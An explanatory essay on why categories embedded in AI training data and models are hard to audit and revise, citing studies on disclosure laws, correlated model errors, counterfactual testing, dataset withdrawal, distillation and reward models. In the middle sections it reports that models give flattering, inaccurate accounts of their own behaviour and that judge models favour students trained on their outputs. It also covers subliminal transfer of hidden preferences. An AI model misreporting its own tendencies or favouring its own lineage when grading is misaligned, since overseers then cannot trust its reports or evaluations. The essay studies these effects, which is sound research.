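The gap is zero, so the program passes. But suppose 20 of these applicants are nonbinary, and the program rejected 16 of them because their identity documents didn't match the form. Their approval rate is 20%, but the auditor can't calculate it because nothing in the bank's records distinguishes them from the other applicants. More data of the same kind or a better fairness formula wouldn't help, since the auditor would still be using the same column. The auditor would need information from outside the system, such as a survey or a file of complaints.

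Research tests can have the same limit. Ghosh and Caliskan could compare an image generator's default person with its pictures of nonbinary people only because they had written prompts for nonbinary people. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested language models that screen job applicants. The gender comparisons it reports are all between male and female versions of a résumé, for example with "He/him" changed to "She/her" or "Neil" to "Neila". These comparisons could miss a model that rejected every applicant who used "they/them".

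### What disclosure laws leave out

If auditors knew why a developer had chosen a category, they could ask what it leaves out. The EU's AI Act and a California law, AB 2013, now require developers to publish summaries of their training data. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that these summaries give some idea of what a dataset contains but very little explanation of why. For example, outsiders don't know how OpenAI, Google and Anthropic prioritise the pages their web crawlers collect. Orr cites research showing that such priorities can favour older, well-linked English-language pages from institutions.

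The legal texts mostly support this. The EU's requirements are in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), and California's are in *Civil Code section 3111*.

| Subject | EU template | California law |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Large public datasets, and the top 10% of scraped web domains by amount of content | Sources or owners of the datasets |
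| Amount of data | One of three broad ranges | General ranges are enough |
| Share from each source | Not required | Not listed |
| Filtering | Steps against illegal content, but not selection to improve the model | Whether the developer cleaned or processed the data, and for what purpose |
| Labels | A general description of data that people labelled for the developer | The types of labels used |

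The middle range for text in the EU's template runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. The strict and loose versions of FineWeb-Edu would both fall in it, although the loose one is four times as large. The template has developers describe their "general approach" if they used only part of a large public dataset. Otherwise, the Commission kept "the precise manner in which providers curate the data" confidential to protect trade secrets. Developers have a real interest in this secrecy, since a rival could copy a good filter for free, but the filter also contains many of the categories.

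California law asks for more of the reasons than Orr's argument suggests, because it requires disclosure of the purpose of any cleaning, but a "high-level summary" is enough. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier draft asked for "a description", and that legislators weakened it after objections about trade secrets and feasibility. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers cleaning in one sentence, which mentions "a variety of techniques" for improving performance and accuracy. That could describe removing duplicates, or filtering with a word list like the one that removed many harmless pages about gay people from C4. Shen and colleagues found Anthropic's disclosure the most detailed of the three they compared, and Google's about as brief as OpenAI's.

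Vague disclosures may even help the law survive in court. xAI sued to block it, arguing in part that it forces companies to reveal trade secrets. A federal court denied the challenge in March 2026, and xAI is appealing. LawAI, a legal research organisation, points out that the trade-secret argument becomes much weaker if the state accepts disclosures as general as OpenAI's.

In Europe, the first problem was finding public summaries of training content. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for them in January 2026. They found four, plus a Microsoft document that resembled one, and nothing from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. The Commission could not yet enforce the rule requiring these summaries. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*,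 reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, so the availability of summaries may have changed.

Blankvoort and colleagues graded the five documents on up to 242 points, giving each point an "importance score" they chose themselves. The highest-scoring document, for the Swiss model family Apertus, got 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Because the points follow the template, a developer could get full marks without naming any quality threshold. The reviewers also wanted to know why the template includes some fields and not others, but the Commission had settled its final form in private.

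Longer documents might not solve this. Orr argues that developers build datasets by trial and error, then describe the process as a series of orderly steps. Orr and Crawford (2024), in *The social construction of datasets*, had earlier studied this process through interviews with dataset creators. The FineWeb paper is a useful exception because it reports a failed first attempt at removing duplicates. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, sees a similar gap in companies' safety claims. A company decides what "safe" means and when it has tested enough, but no rule requires it to disclose these as decisions.

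### Models are poor witnesses

An auditor could simply ask a model how it behaves, but this works only if the model can predict its own behaviour accurately. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested 12 models on nine sets of behaviour, such as lying under pressure. In one set, they measured how often a model gave up a correct answer when the user pushed back, for each MMLU subject, and asked the model to predict those rates. The table shows how well different predictions matched the measured behaviour.

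| Prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Its answer about AI agents in general, from the same description | 0.16 |
| Its answer about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Its answer about AI agents in general, after seeing the questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, after seeing the questions | 0.35 |
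| The measured behaviour of other models, on average | 0.53 |

Asking a model about itself worked no better than asking it about AI in general, and its answers about itself were more flattering. The rates of harmful behaviour it gave for itself were 15 percentage points lower than those it gave for AI in general. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never give in to pushback on any subject. Newer and larger models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, were no better at identifying which tendencies were their own.

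The little direct evidence suggests that models describe their categories no more reliably than their habits. In *The Mercurial Top-Level Ontology of Large Language Models*, Köhler and Neuhaus (2024) asked ChatGPT 3.5 for the most general categories it used. It listed categories from the philosophical literature, which were not necessarily the ones it used in its other answers. In a single session it described national flags as both physical and abstract, then as physical and not abstract. That model is now very old, but the result fits the more recent behavioural finding that models' ratings of importance match their own summaries poorly. It also suggests caution when a chatbot offers other ideas of a human on request, because it may be able to describe an alternative from its training text and never use it.

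Self-reports are sometimes informative. *Don't Ask* (2026) lists studies in which models detected a concept that researchers had planted in their internal calculations or, after extra training, correctly reported how much weight they gave to different factors. In both cases the researchers already knew the right answer, but an auditor looking for an unknown category would not.

### Models that make the same mistakes

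Another check is to put the same question to several models and investigate where they disagree, but this works only if their mistakes differ. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with one right answer and three wrong ones. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong answers at random. Comparing two mistaken models would therefore expose the error in 40% of cases instead of 67%.

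A second set of 349 models gave a similar result, with 42% agreement compared with 13% expected by chance. Models agreed more when they shared a company or an underlying design. More accurate models also made mistakes that were more alike, even when they came from different companies, so replacing an old pair of models with a better one could make the check weaker.

Part of this agreement may have harmless causes. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, and if the answer key is wrong, good models will agree on a correct answer that is marked wrong. Such cases should also make up a larger share of the recorded errors of very accurate models. But these explanations apply less well to the researchers' hiring simulation, which used real résumés and no answer key. Twenty simulated firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms had chosen at random,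 only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, of applicants would have had no interviews. When each firm used a language model picked at random, about 20% had none. Some of these applicants may have been unsuitable, in which case careful human recruiters would have rejected them too.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even closer agreement in forecasting. On 568 yes-or-no questions, the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. This is weaker evidence of shared beliefs than it looks, because each error is the forecast probability minus the outcome, and the outcomes are the same for every model. If two forecasters answered 50% to every question, their errors would have a correlation of 1 even if they shared no beliefs about the world.

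Shared categories are a plausible source of shared errors, since several teams have copied FineWeb-Edu's definition of educational value and many draw on the same web crawl, but neither study measured categories. Shared errors also distort automatic grading. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark the others, less accurate models scored too high because wrong answers that matched the grading model's own were marked correct.

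### Methods that can find them

Five methods get around some of these obstacles, and they need very different kinds of access.

| Method | What it needs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual test | The ability to change inputs and see the outputs | Features that nobody thinks of changing |
| Multiverse analysis | Data, code and enough computing power to rebuild the system | Options that nobody lists |
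| Data audit | The dataset, and preferably what the developer removed | What the model learned from the data |
| Probing | The numbers inside the model | Concepts that nobody has labelled |
| Consulting the people affected | Their time and trust | Patterns that no individual can see |

**Counterfactual tests** are the cheapest for an outsider. The test on care records changed only a person's gender, which somebody had to choose in advance. Arcuschin and colleagues automated that choice:

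1. A language model reads 30 applications and proposes features that might affect the decision.
2. It writes two versions of many applications, one that emphasises the feature and one that removes or reverses it.
3. The model under test decides on both versions.
4. A program checks whether the changed decisions go mostly in one direction. It discards any feature that the tested model gave as a reason in more than 30% of those cases.

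The remaining factors affect decisions but seldom appear in the model's explanations. For example, Claude Sonnet 4's loan approval rate was 3.7 percentage points higher when an application mentioned a minority religion, but only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed cited religion. For one pair of otherwise matching applications, one response described the level of debt as an insurmountable concern, while the other described it as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness. The method also found effects that earlier studies of hiring had not looked for. QwQ-32B's interview rate, for instance, was 4 percentage points higher for applicants who spoke Spanish.

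The test can't show whether such an effect is unfair. For some jobs, for example, speaking Spanish is a good reason to interview someone. A language model produces the test's list of features from the applications alone, so the list will probably omit anything the form has no place for. It may also omit other features if that model shares the tested model's blind spots.

**Multiverse analysis** tests the designers' decisions instead of the applicants' details. The simplest version changes one decision and repeats the analysis, as researchers did when they replaced healthcare cost with a count of illnesses. A full multiverse analysis runs every combination of reasonable options. Five decisions with three options each give 3⁵ = 243 results, and the designer can see which conclusions hold in nearly all of them. The hiring tests did this on a small scale by signalling gender in several ways,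 including pronouns, first names and explicit labels. For Claude Sonnet 4, all four versions that passed every check gave women an advantage, which ranged from 2.8 to 5.1 points depending on the wording.

A credit model is easy to rebuild 243 times, but nobody can afford to pretrain a leading language model that often. Developers therefore test their filters on small models and assume the results carry over. Outsiders usually can't run even these small tests, because they have neither the data nor the code.

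**Data audits** produced much of the best evidence on quality filters, including the count of pages that C4's word list removed. Researchers could count those pages because they could compare the data with and without the filter. Shen and colleagues distinguish several weaker kinds of access. With membership access, an outsider can ask whether a particular document is in the dataset. The owner of a hobby forum could learn that her pages are missing, but not which threshold removed them. A sample shows what the data looks like, but not all the choices behind it. A description alone is very hard to check against the model's output, because a model can learn from a page and never reproduce it.

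In **probing**, a researcher records a model's internal numbers while it reads many texts, then trains a simple classifier to predict some property of each text from those numbers. If the classifier succeeds, the numbers contain information about that property. Probing can reveal information that is missing from the model's answers. *Don't Ask* cites a study in which a model's internal numbers showed signs that it had detected a planted concept, even when it answered that it had not.

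A probe may find information that plays no part in the model's decisions, so researchers also alter the model's internal numbers and see whether the output changes. Probe results can also be hard to interpret. *Don't Ask* notes that probes for emotion respond to the emotions of any character in a text, so a signal for fear doesn't show that the model represents itself as afraid. Probing also requires labelled examples, so researchers can only probe for categories that somebody has already thought of.

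**Consulting the people affected** is the most direct way to learn about a category neither the designers nor the auditors had considered. The nonbinary applicants in the bank example know what happened to them. The three native speakers of African American Language who read C4 pages noticed errors the dialect classifier's scores had not revealed. But three readers can't represent everyone who uses the dialect. People also can't report a pattern they have no way to observe. For example, a woman whose care summary omits her delirium doesn't see the version a man would have received.

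The methods work best together. A complaint can suggest a missing category, and a counterfactual test can then measure how much difference that category makes.

### Could evidence refute a claim about hidden ontology?

Some claims about what AI systems assume seem to fit any result. If a chatbot gives one definition of a human, a critic can say its ontology is narrow, and if it gives several, the critic can say they all describe the same thing, as Haghighi and colleagues did. They may be right, but it is hard to say what answer would have changed their minds. Köhler and Neuhaus acknowledge a related problem. ChatGPT's answers vary so much that some may contradict the ontology they derived from its answers, so they published their transcripts to let readers check the reasoning. They also doubt that a language model has an ontology in any usual sense, and use the word only for what its texts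 imply.

The objection is weak against claims about written categories. The NTSB could read the list of classes in Uber's software, so an entry for people pushing bicycles would have disproved the claim that the software had no such class. The objection is also weak against claims about hidden factors in a decision. Under Arcuschin and colleagues' definition, a feature is not a hidden factor if changing it flips decisions about equally often in both directions, or if the model regularly gives it as a reason.

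One counterexample can refute a claim that a model can't represent something, as GPT-4o's one tree with roots showed. The remaining claim is usually about the model's defaults, which are a matter of frequency. For example, to test the claim that a model treats land as the property of individuals unless told otherwise, a researcher could write 200 requests for help with dividing land, set in places where clans and individuals both own it, and leave the type of ownership unstated. Readers who didn't know the claim would mark each of the model's answers by a rule written beforehand. If most answers asked who owned the land or allowed for shared ownership, the claim would be false.

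If a critic accepts no such test, the claim is an interpretation. It may still point to something worth measuring, but it shouldn't count as a finding about the model. People who deny an effect also need an adequate test, because a small one that finds nothing proves little. The effect of religion on loans was a net difference of about 90 approvals in a comparison of 2,500 applications. With 50 applications, the expected difference would have been about two.

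## Why are embedded categories hard to revise?

A category can stay in use long after researchers publish evidence against it. Ding and colleagues explained in 2021 why the $50,000 income threshold in UCI Adult gives misleading results, but researchers were still using it in 2026. By the time anyone finds a fault in a dataset, other people have copied the dataset, compared their results with it and trained models on it, so a correction has to reach all of those users.

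### A few datasets from a few institutions

Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, measured how far researchers rely on the same datasets. They took their data from Papers With Code, a public catalogue of machine-learning papers, and grouped the papers into 133 communities by task, such as face recognition. For each community they calculated the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income:

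G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄),

where xᵢ is the number of times papers used dataset i, n is the number of datasets and x̄ is the average number of uses. They then multiplied G by n/(n − 1) to correct for small samples. The result is 0 if papers use every dataset equally and 1 if they all use the same one.

Suppose papers in a research community used four datasets 70, 10, 10 and 10 times. The differences between every ordered pair of counts add up to 360, so the Gini coefficient is G = 360 / (2 × 16 × 25) = 0.45, or 0.60 after correcting for the small number of datasets. The median for real communities in 2020 was also 0.60. After allowing for the size and age of each community, Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient had risen by 0.113 since 2015, though by less in research on language.

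In half of the computer vision communities, researchers borrowed at least 71.9% of their datasets from other tasks. Only 7.49% of papers on generating images used a dataset made for that purpose. Researchers can therefore end up judging generated images by categories designed for recognising objects.

Koch and colleagues could trace 43,140 uses of datasets, and more than half involved datasets introduced by twelve institutions. Some of this concentration is reasonable, because large datasets are expensive and some need medical records or driving logs that few organisations hold. A shared dataset also lets a poorly funded laboratory compete without building its own. The figures may not describe current research, because the catalogue they come from depends partly on volunteers and the study ended before chatbots became widespread.

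Concentration could even make revision easier, because one correction to a popular dataset would help thousands of users, although they would all have to switch to the corrected version.

### Withdrawn datasets that stayed in use

In April 2019, the creators of two large collections of pictures of people took them offline. MS-Celeb-1M was for face recognition, and DukeMTMC was for tracking people across several cameras. Critics had objected to how the creators collected the pictures and how others used them. The complaints were not mainly about categories, but a dataset with bad labels would spread in the same way.

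*Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) examined about a fifth of the papers that cited each dataset or a derivative of it, to find what remained.

| After the withdrawal | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC |
|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | Still on two archive sites | No copy found |
| Derived datasets still available with original images | 5 | 2 |
| Code repositories still offering models trained on it | 20 | None found |
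| Uses in the sampled papers from 2020 | 54 | 73 |

If the samples were representative, the full totals for 2020 would be about 275 and 370 uses. Some of those projects must have begun before the withdrawal, so the counts don't show how quickly use declined afterwards. But derived versions were enough to keep DukeMTMC in use. It had more recorded uses than MS-Celeb-1M, even though the researchers could find no copy of the original DukeMTMC dataset.

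Peng and colleagues identified 41 derivatives of these two datasets and a third, Labeled Faces in the Wild. Twenty-one made a new application possible, such as recognising people who wear masks. Seven added labels, including gender, race and "attractiveness". A creator who corrects the original dataset has no control over its derivatives.

Licences did little to help. The licence for MS-Celeb-1M allowed only non-commercial research, but just 3 of 21 repositories with models trained on it kept that restriction. The creators also gave users little reason to stop using the data. Microsoft told a journalist that it had removed the data because "the research challenge is over". One of DukeMTMC's creators apologised for breaking research ethics guidelines, but not through the dataset's official channels.

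Crawford and Paglen warn that deleting every copy of an old dataset would deprive researchers of data they need to understand the systems trained on it. *AI Competitions and Benchmarks* (2024) describes a compromise for a dataset of Boston house prices with a known social bias. The data stays public so that others can reproduce old results and study the bias, with advice against using it for anything else.

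### Corrections that don't reach the copies

Revision should be easiest when an official body has already decided on the right version. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, tested this with corrections to European Union laws. The EU publishes each correction as a separate notice and leaves the original text in place, so a dataset that collects only the originals will keep the mistakes.

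Gracia searched EurlexResources, a public dataset for training legal language models, for 2,082 passages that the EU had corrected. The dataset contained 1,989 of them, or 95.5%, in the uncorrected form. In a random sample of 100 corrections, 46 changed something serious, such as the meaning, a figure or whom a rule covered. For example, the French text of one directive said that employers must keep certain records for at least one year, when the correct period was two.

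peS2o, a corpus of scientific papers, contained about 12,200 retracted papers, and for 79% of them nothing in the corpus mentioned the retraction.

These counts have weaknesses. One AI model made almost all the judgements, and Gracia had to change the search rule for the legal texts after it failed a first check. Gracia also co-founded a company that develops the measuring tool. Still, a dataset with no correction notices would probably keep most of the errors. It is less clear that the errors reach users, because a model trained on the legal texts preferred the uncorrected passages no more often than the model it was built from.

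No official journal publishes the right answer for a disputed category, so its critics first have to persuade people that it is wrong. They then face the same problem with copies.

### A better benchmark breaks the record

Revising a benchmark makes new scores hard to compare with old ones, so researchers also have a practical reason to keep one they know is flawed. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions and its owners remove 200 that rest on a bad category. If last year's model was tested on the old version and this year's on the new one, a difference in their scores may come from the change in questions rather than the models.

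| | Old test (1,000 questions) | New test (800 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's model | 800 right (80.0%) | 610 right (76.3%) |
| This year's model | 812 right (81.2%) | 632 right (79.0%) |

The published scores would fall from 80.0% to 79.0%, even though the newer model is better on both versions of the test. Nobody could see the improvement without running both models on the same version. That is easy unless the developer has withdrawn the older model, in which case the two years can't be compared.

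Each researcher faces a version of this choice alone. Koch and colleagues point out that a single agreed measure makes it easy to judge whether a new method is better, and that researchers reuse well-known benchmarks to give their work legitimacy. An author who tests on a revised benchmark that nobody else uses may get a more meaningful score but can't compare it with other researchers' results. This helps explain why Ding and colleagues kept the $50,000 threshold in their main new dataset.

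Revising a benchmark may disrupt comparisons with earlier results less than researchers fear. For example, image classifiers kept nearly the same ranking on a new set of ImageNet images in 2019. But those images had the same classes as the old ones. If a benchmark's owners change what counts as a correct answer, the ranking could also change, and sometimes it should.

### What passes from one model to the next

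Models now write, filter and grade much of the training data for later models. A developer who replaces a faulty dataset may therefore reintroduce the fault by using a model trained on that dataset to prepare the new one. Training one model (the student) on the output of another (the teacher) is called distillation.

Some experiments have found that a preference can pass through data that seems to have nothing to do with it, an effect known as subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual procedure:

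1. A prompt tells the teacher that it loves a particular animal.
2. The teacher continues lists of three-digit numbers, and a filter removes any answer that contains anything else.
3. The student trains on 10,000 of these answers and never sees the prompt about the animal.
4. The researchers ask the student questions such as what its favourite animal is.

In one test, a Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training and 50.4% afterwards. The rise was this large only when the test used the same system prompt as the training, a line telling the model that it was Qwen. With no system prompt, the trained model mentioned wolves in 12.9% of its answers.

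The effect also depended on LoRA, a training method that freezes a model's weights and learns a small addition to them. The effect disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all the weights. For a grid of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, LoRA at rank 8 trains 8 × (4,000 + 4,000) = 64,000 numbers instead of 16 million. The preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and the preference for eagles at rank 64.

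*Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a related result for models that process pictures. A student model was trained on number labels for an unrelated task, produced by a teacher that preferred a particular animal and had started from the same model. After the researchers removed animal names from the descriptions, the student's wording was closer to the teacher's in 168 cases and a control student's was closer in 71, with 95 ties. So the student had picked up more than the favourite animal. But lists of numbers seem an unreliable way to transmit a preference, and a teacher can do it much more directly through ordinary training text.

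In *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B write biographies of people in six professions, then trained the same model on a mixture of these and real biographies. The synthetic share ranged from zero to half. Adding synthetic biographies made the model more accurate at identifying men's professions and less accurate at identifying women's. The model also recommended higher salaries for both, with a larger increase for men.

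In most versions, the prompts asked for biased text, so the experiment shows what biased data does, not how biased ordinary synthetic data is. The version whose prompts contained no gender cues is more informative, and it produced the largest disparities in the hiring test. A developer could therefore pass on a bias just by not checking how many men and women the teacher model wrote about.

A teacher model can also pass on its standards just by marking work. *Cyborg Data* (2025) trained essay-scoring programs on a mixture of human marks and stricter marks from a larger model. As the larger model's share of the marks grew, the programs scored every demographic group the researchers examined more harshly. A check for gaps between groups could miss this change because the standard shifted for everyone.

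### Judges that favour their own students

If a model that generates training data also judges the results, its preferences can affect both the training and the test. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained separate copies of two smaller models on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the trained models against one another.

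Suppose GPT-4o's student wins 60% of its contests with Gemini's student when GPT-4o is the judge, and 40% when Gemini is. Its average win rate is 50%, and its rate under its own teacher is a fifth higher than that, so its excess is 20%. Gemini's student wins 60% when Gemini is the judge and 40% when GPT-4o is, so its excess is also 20%. The preference leakage score is the average of the two excesses, here 20%. The table shows the real scores, averaged over two benchmarks.

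| Teachers, who were also the judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

If the two students were equally good, a score of 27.9% would mean that each judge gave its own student about 64% of the wins. A bias of that size is enough to reverse many comparisons between similar models. The bias grew with the share of synthetic text in the training data and was largest in the smallest students.

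The scores near zero are harder to interpret because they measure only disagreement between judges. Either GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 judged each other's students fairly, or they shared the same preferences and favoured both models' students. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that different models often give very similar answers, and warns that this undermines the usual advice to learn from several teachers.

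Other tests have found much less favouritism. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), two large models judged feedback that smaller models had written on stories. They gave their own model families win rates only 3.8% and 2.6% higher than the other judges did. The favouritism may have been smaller because the models from the judges' families had not been trained on the judges' answers for the experiment.

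### How much retraining does it take?

The obvious remedy is to train the model again on better examples. Developers often do this with a reward model, which learns from people's choices between answers and then scores new answers during post-training. In theory, this training gives each answer a probability proportional to

P_base(answer) × e^(β × reward),

where P_base is the probability before the training and β sets how strongly the reward counts. Suppose that a base model answers a question with "love" 60% of the time and "freedom" 40%. With β = 1, a reward 0.41 higher for "freedom" would make the two equally likely, because e^0.41 ≈ 1.5. But the reward model is itself built from a language model. If it prefers "love" by 0.41 instead, the share of "love" rises to about 69%. The same leaning has then counted twice.

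*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) reports that this can happen in practice. The study had ten leading reward models, built from Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama, score single words as answers to 54 prompts, including "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built from Gemma ranked words about relationships higher than those built from Llama did, and words about individual achievement lower. The differences were moderate, at 0.40 to 0.43 times the typical spread of the rankings.

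The researchers then trained their own reward models from both bases with identical data and settings. The gap was widest at the start and narrowed during training, but removing most of it took about 100,000 human choices. A third family, Qwen, still differed from both after that many choices. In another team's reward models, a striking gap remained after more than 630,000 choices, though that team deliberately used a method that preserved more of the original model.

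A developer who collects 20,000 new choices from a wider range of people might therefore change a model less than expected, because the old base would still influence the result. Christian and colleagues tested only two kinds of value in their training runs, on models with two or three billion weights. Their evidence also comes from single words, which differ greatly from full conversations. The number of choices needed to revise another category could be much larger or smaller.

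### Cheaper remedies

Some repairs don't require retraining the model. Gracia showed five models the original and corrected versions of 59 legal passages and asked which one applied. Without labels, the models chose the corrected version 53% of the time, which is close to chance. Naming the law made no difference. When each passage had its date and a label marking it as original or corrected, the four larger models chose correctly at least 99% of the time, and the smallest did so 65% of the time.

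This test was easy because the labels made the answer almost obvious, and it doesn't show what effect such labels would have in training data. But it suggests that a dataset's owner could keep an old version for the record without leaving users to guess which version is current.

Li, Chen and colleagues tried three fixes for biased synthetic text: adding a warning to it, masking words that identify a group, and training the model to keep its own text statistically close to real text. Each helped with some tasks and kinds of bias, but none worked for all of them.

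Asking for an alternative can work immediately, as it did with GPT-4o's tree. But the next user still gets the default, and people can ask only for what they know is missing.

The biggest measured improvement in any of these cases came when the developer of the health-care software tried changing what the program predicts to a combination of cost and health. This change was unusually simple because one company controlled the formula and the hospitals already held the necessary records.

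### One standard or several?

All these remedies depend on someone knowing what the revised category should be, but people often disagree. Data cannot settle whether love or freedom is the greatest thing, and a reward model that ranks them equally also reflects a value judgment.

One response is to offer more categories. In the earlier bank example, a third gender option would reveal the 20% approval rate for the 20 nonbinary applicants. The margin of error would be roughly 18 percentage points, but the gap from everyone else's 60% is large enough to notice. If the bank instead added five options and four of these applicants chose each, a single decision would move a group's rate by 25 points. The auditor would have to merge the groups again to get a useful estimate, and some applicants might object.

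More detailed records can also harm the people they describe. An applicant may not want a bank to know their gender identity. Peng and colleagues list added gender and race labels among the ethical risks of derived datasets, because others can use the labels to classify and identify people. Yet Yang and colleagues needed similar labels to check whether ImageNet's pictures showed a fair range of people.

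The case for a single standard is strongest when the purpose is to compare things. A health ministry can't tell whether a disease is becoming more common if each hospital defines it differently or the definition changes every year. Some systems also have to act on one answer. A car can keep several guesses about what an object in the road is, but it has to make a single decision about braking.

But a single standard gives its owners great influence, and its funders may have interests of their own. In Koch and colleagues' data, companies, the US military or the Chinese government were the only funders of four of the eight main face-recognition datasets. Koch and colleagues recommend more money for people at less wealthy institutions to create datasets, but caution that rewarding dataset work in general may not be enough, since researchers already create many new datasets but still use the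 old ones.

The two approaches can be combined when the categories are written down. A hospital can keep using the official code for a death, so that national figures stay comparable, and record the family's own account beside it to preserve what the code leaves out. When the official list changes, staff can classify a sample of deaths under both versions to measure how much of any rise or fall in the figures comes from the new definitions. This takes time, and the family's account will have little influence if every decision still depends on the code.

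Such a system would also need regular revision. Peng and colleagues found that the main ethical concerns about ImageNet and Labeled Faces in the Wild surfaced more than a decade after their release, as the technology became usable in products and opinions changed. A committee can schedule reviews of a written list and amend it, but when a category exists only in a model's weights, the developer has to retrain the model and test whether the old default has come back.
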